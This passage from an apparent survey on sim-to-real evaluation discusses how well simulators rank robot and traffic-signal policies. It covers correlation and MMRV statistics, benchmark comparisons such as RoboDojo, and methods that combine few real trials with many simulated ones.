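After a few changes to Habitat's settings, the correlations rose to 0.88 and 0.84, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. Kadian and colleagues searched for settings that raised the correlation, so the figures would probably be somewhat lower for new policies. Nine policies are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. With nine points, the usual 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.60 runs from −0.10 to 0.90.

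### Correlation and ranking errors

Let $p_i$ be the real score of policy $i$, $y_i$ its simulated score and $K$ the number of policies. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2\,\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}.$$

It is 1 when the simulated scores lie on a rising straight line against the real ones, even if every one of them is 20 points too low. Counting the reversed pairs measures the ranking directly, but treats a mix-up between near-equals like one between the best and the worst. Robot researchers therefore often report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which came from SIMPLER. For each policy, it takes the largest real gap to any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and then averages:

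$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\ \max_{j\ \text{misordered with}\ i} |p_i-p_j|.$$

Suppose three policies succeed in 60, 50 and 20 per cent of real trials and in 30, 40 and 10 per cent of simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is 0.84. The simulator reverses only the top two policies, whose real success rates differ by 0.1, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or 0.067. Choosing the policy with the highest simulated success rate gives a real success rate 10 percentage points below that of the best policy.

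In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) works out how large that loss can be when only the statistic is known. If the simulator's single top-ranked policy on a task is $L$ points worse than the best policy, both policies belong to a misordered pair with a gap of $L$. Each adds at least $L$ to the sum, so $L \le K \times \text{MMRV}/2$, and the example above reaches this limit. A correlation guarantees much less because it depends on squared errors, so many small mistakes lower it only a little. Unless $1-r^2$ is below about $2.92/K$, the loss could be total in the worst case.

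| Policies | 95% interval around a measured correlation of 0.9 | Correlation needed to guarantee anything | MMRV needed to guarantee a loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 | above 0.63 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | above 0.71 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | above 0.85 | 0.010 |

Testing more policies gives a more precise estimate of the correlation, but it also creates more ways to pick the wrong policy, so the same correlation guarantees less. It takes at least four policies for a perfect ranking to be unlikely by chance (1 in 24), and about ten for the correlation's confidence interval to be narrow enough to be useful.

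None of the 51 correlations that Viola collected from eleven robot papers guarantees that choosing a policy by its simulated score loses at most five points. The MMRV guarantees this in 7 of 48 cases. These guarantees cover the worst case, and real simulators usually do better. For one robot, SIMPLER's matched scenes had a correlation of 0.94 with reality, which allows a loss of up to 33.5 points on the published results, but the actual loss was 1.7. When Viola scored SIMPLER against another laboratory's real trials, however, choosing a policy for each task by its simulated score lost 41.5 points. Using the single policy with the best real average for every task would have lost 25.5.

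Pooling results from several tasks can make a simulator look better at comparing policies than it is. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 method-task pairs because rankings of only four methods per task are unstable. But hard tasks tend to be hard in both simulation and reality, so a simulator that can't tell two policies apart may still correlate well with reality. Viola found an automatic checker for web agents with a correlation of 0.93, but scores based only on each task's average difficulty would have matched it.

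The MMRV can also miss errors in how a simulator ranks policies by their average score, since it compares policies only within a task. Suppose that in the real world policy A scores 0.8 and 0.4 on two tasks and policy B scores 0.4 and 0.5. If the simulator gives A 0.5 and 0.4 and B 0.4 and 0.9, it orders the policies correctly on both tasks and the MMRV is 0. But A has the higher real average and B has the higher simulated one, so a team that uses the simulated averages to choose a single policy for both tasks picks the wrong one. A paper should therefore report every policy's real and simulated score on each task.

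### What recent benchmarks report

*DREAM* (2026) rebuilt two table-top tasks in simulation and ran the same trained policies there and on the robot, from matched object positions. The correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99, and the MMRV was zero on both tasks, meaning the simulator ranked the policies correctly, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low. But there were only three kinds of policy, which would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks and four kinds of policy. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with a public leaderboard of real trials, and agreement improved as the number of trials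 increased.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest benchmarks with both simulated and real tasks, gives a less favorable picture. It tested 30 models on 42 simulated tasks and ten of those models on 18 real tasks. The simulated and real tasks are not matched one to one, and the models trained on separate demonstrations for each setting, so the leaderboards compare retrained models rather than fixed policies.

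| Model | Simulated score | Rank | Real score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.41 | 1 | 22.9 | 1 |
| X-VLA | 10.13 | 2 | 7.6 | 5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.93 | 3 | 7.9 | 4 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.40 | 4 | 4.1 | 8 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.82 | 5 | 9.0 | 3 |
| π0 | 3.48 | 6 | 5.8 | 7 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 2.85 | 7 | 5.9 | 6 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.48 | 8 | 12.0 | 2 |
| DM0 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.0 | 10 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.23 | 10 | 1.6 | 9 |

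The rank correlation is 0.58, and 14 of the 45 pairs change order. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 0.81 for RoboDojo covered eight models. InternVLA-A1 alone accounts for six of the reversals. Some of the others are noise, since repeated real evaluations of one model varied by up to 1.2 points and GR00T-N1.7 leads π0 by only 0.1. The excellent-looking MMRV of 0.045 is mainly due to nearly every model failing at nearly everything, which keeps the real gaps small. Simulation did pick the best model, but a reader using it to find the second best would have chosen X-VLA over InternVLA-A1.

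### Which simulated number to use

Policies can be ranked by several measures from a single simulator. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) compared such measures using 13 saved policies from two Isaac Gym training runs for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They ranked the policies by how well they stepped in place on the real robot, then calculated each measure's rank correlation with that ranking. The training reward, which many people would use to pick a policy, had a negative correlation. The correlation was below 0.25 for a fresh test in MuJoCo and slightly lower for a test in which a trained attacker pushed the robot's joints.

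Khor and Weng's own indicator did best. It scores a policy by its average reward over the states the robot visited in MuJoCo, after shifting weight towards low-reward states up to a fixed limit. The rank correlation reached 0.55 at the best limit. A random ordering of 13 policies does that well about one time in forty, and they tried several limits, so the evidence is modest. Their proof that the indicator never ranks worse than plain simulation has a gap, because it treats a smaller upper bound on an error as a smaller error.

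In a harder test, five policies walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. MuJoCo ranked them in the same order as the real robot when they were scored by a reward for overall performance. When the same runs were scored by a reward for stability alone, the rank correlation was −0.3, which the new indicator raised to as much as 0.9. Five policies are too few to make either correlation very reliable, but a simulator can apparently rank policies correctly on one metric and incorrectly on another, so a validation covers only the metric it used.

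### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A good ranking says little about how often a robot will succeed. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate that rate by measuring the simulator's error on a few real trials and subtracting it from many simulated ones. They run $n$ trials twice, on the robot and in a simulated copy of the same scene, and $N$ more in simulation only. With real outcomes $Y_i$ and simulated outcomes $f_i$, the estimate is

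$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 46 per cent of a large set of simulated trials, and in paired trials it succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the robot and 50 per cent in simulation. Adding the 10-point difference to 46 gives an estimated success rate of 56 per cent on the robot. This estimate is correct on average however wrong the simulator is, because the simulator's average error cancels.

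Whether simulation narrows the interval depends on how well it predicts individual trials. With many simulated trials, the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences $Y_i-f_i$ between real and simulated outcomes. If the two vary equally and have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the real outcomes, so simulation narrows the interval only if $\rho$ exceeds one half.

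Badithela and colleagues tested robot-arm policies on about 120 real objects, using 60 paired trials at a time. When simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the 90 per cent interval from 0.187 to 0.160, which would otherwise have taken over 25 per cent more real trials. The reduction in real trials needed was about 20 per cent at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none when the correlation was near zero. Adding up to 50,000 simulated trials did not narrow the interval below the minimum set by the differences between paired results.

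Exact pairing is laborious, because someone has to rebuild every real scene in the simulator. *X4Val* (2026) trains a model to predict real results from simulations, old logs and related data, but Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, note that its guarantee holds only for large samples. They remove the pairing altogether. For each candidate success rate $\mu$, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against $\mu$ before each real trial:

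$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_t\,(y_t-\mu)\big).$$

Here $y_t$ is the outcome (1 or 0) and $\lambda_t$ is the stake. If $\mu$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The interval contains the candidates whose gamblers have not reached 20. The simulators only set the stakes. Against a candidate of 50 per cent, a simulator that predicts 75 per cent success leads to a stake of 1, and eight successes in a row multiply wealth by $1.5^8$, or 25.6. A simulator that predicts 95 per cent leads to a stake of 1.8, and five successes in a row are enough to pass 20. If the simulator is wrong, the gambler loses money and the interval stays wide but valid.

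The method can use many simulators at once, and it gives more weight to those whose predicted mean and variance fit the real outcomes so far. This offers a direct way to choose between two simulators that disagree about one policy on one metric. Chen and Weng report intervals about half as wide as those of earlier methods, and a third narrower with at most 30 trials. Much of this gain may not come from physics, though, because a large set of made-up probability distributions did about as well as three MuJoCo variants of the robot.

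An interval for one policy's performance does not show which of two policies is better. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Success* that existing methods for combining real and simulated trials do not address comparisons between policies. In principle, one could run both policies from the same starting positions and apply the paired estimate to the difference between their outcomes.

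### When no real system is available

Few traffic researchers can test an experimental policy on a city's traffic lights. Al Rafi and colleagues used SUMO in place of the real world to test policies trained in CityFlow. They added one kind of disturbance at a time, and the effects were usually much larger than the calibration residuals.

| Gap | What changes in SUMO |
|---|---|
| Sensing | noisy counts, dead detectors, or detectors that cover only the last 10 to 100 m |
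| Action | the light changes 20 to 60 seconds late, or US signal rules forbid some changes |
| Dynamics | drivers behave as in rain or snow, or with light or heavy loads |
| Reward | the city also cares about emissions, safety or fairness |

Every gap hurt the unchanged policies. Late signals hurt them most but were also the easiest to repair. Methods that predict traffic at the moment the light changes removed most of the loss, while training under the delay without this prediction recovered little. Dead detectors did the least harm of the sensing problems, but even the best repair often left the controller worse off than no repair. The size of a loss therefore didn't predict how much of it a method could recover. Repairs that estimated what had changed, such as the true vehicle count behind a noisy sensor, tended to beat those that trained the policy to ignore the change, except for dynamics,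 where the two did about equally well.

Results were similar for both base controllers, DQN and PressLight, whose remaining losses agreed within a factor of two in 76 per cent of cases. But every run used one seed, and the team left out pedestrians, although SUMO can simulate them. The team also never combined gaps of different kinds, although a real junction can have dead detectors, late signals and snow on the same day. A more basic limit is that SUMO is itself a simulator, so the experiment can show that a policy is fragile, but it cannot reveal errors that SUMO and CityFlow share or the size of the disturbances in any particular city.

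### How much evidence each claim needs

To rank algorithms, a researcher should retrain them in both simulators and, if the order differs, prefer the simulator whose rankings of earlier methods matched the real system, using the same metric and similar tasks. The lead in the new comparison should also be larger than the real gaps that simulator has previously got wrong. Even then, the validation applies only to the policies it included. Viola shows that extending a 95 per cent guarantee to one new policy requires at least 19 validated policies, and the robot studies have at most eight. Without any real ranking, the researcher can claim only that the order depends on the simulator. A ranking that holds in both simulators and under each of Sim2Signal's gaps is more robust, but it may not hold on the real system.

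Choosing a policy to deploy requires less of the simulator, which only has to keep the best candidate on the shortlist. The team can then test the top few on the real system and choose from the results. Viola estimates that, in seven of eight robot validations, such a shortlist would cut the number of real trials by 21 to 100 per cent and still give a 95 per cent chance of choosing a policy within five points of the best. The estimate assumes that the published success rates are exact, so a team should keep one or two more candidates than the calculation gives. If two simulators produce different shortlists, testing the candidates from both is safest.

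A claim about real performance, such as "this robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time", needs real trials of that policy, sampled from the conditions in which it will be used. Simulated trials can narrow the confidence interval if the outcomes of paired simulated and real trials have a correlation well above 0.5. Otherwise, the money is better spent on more real trials.
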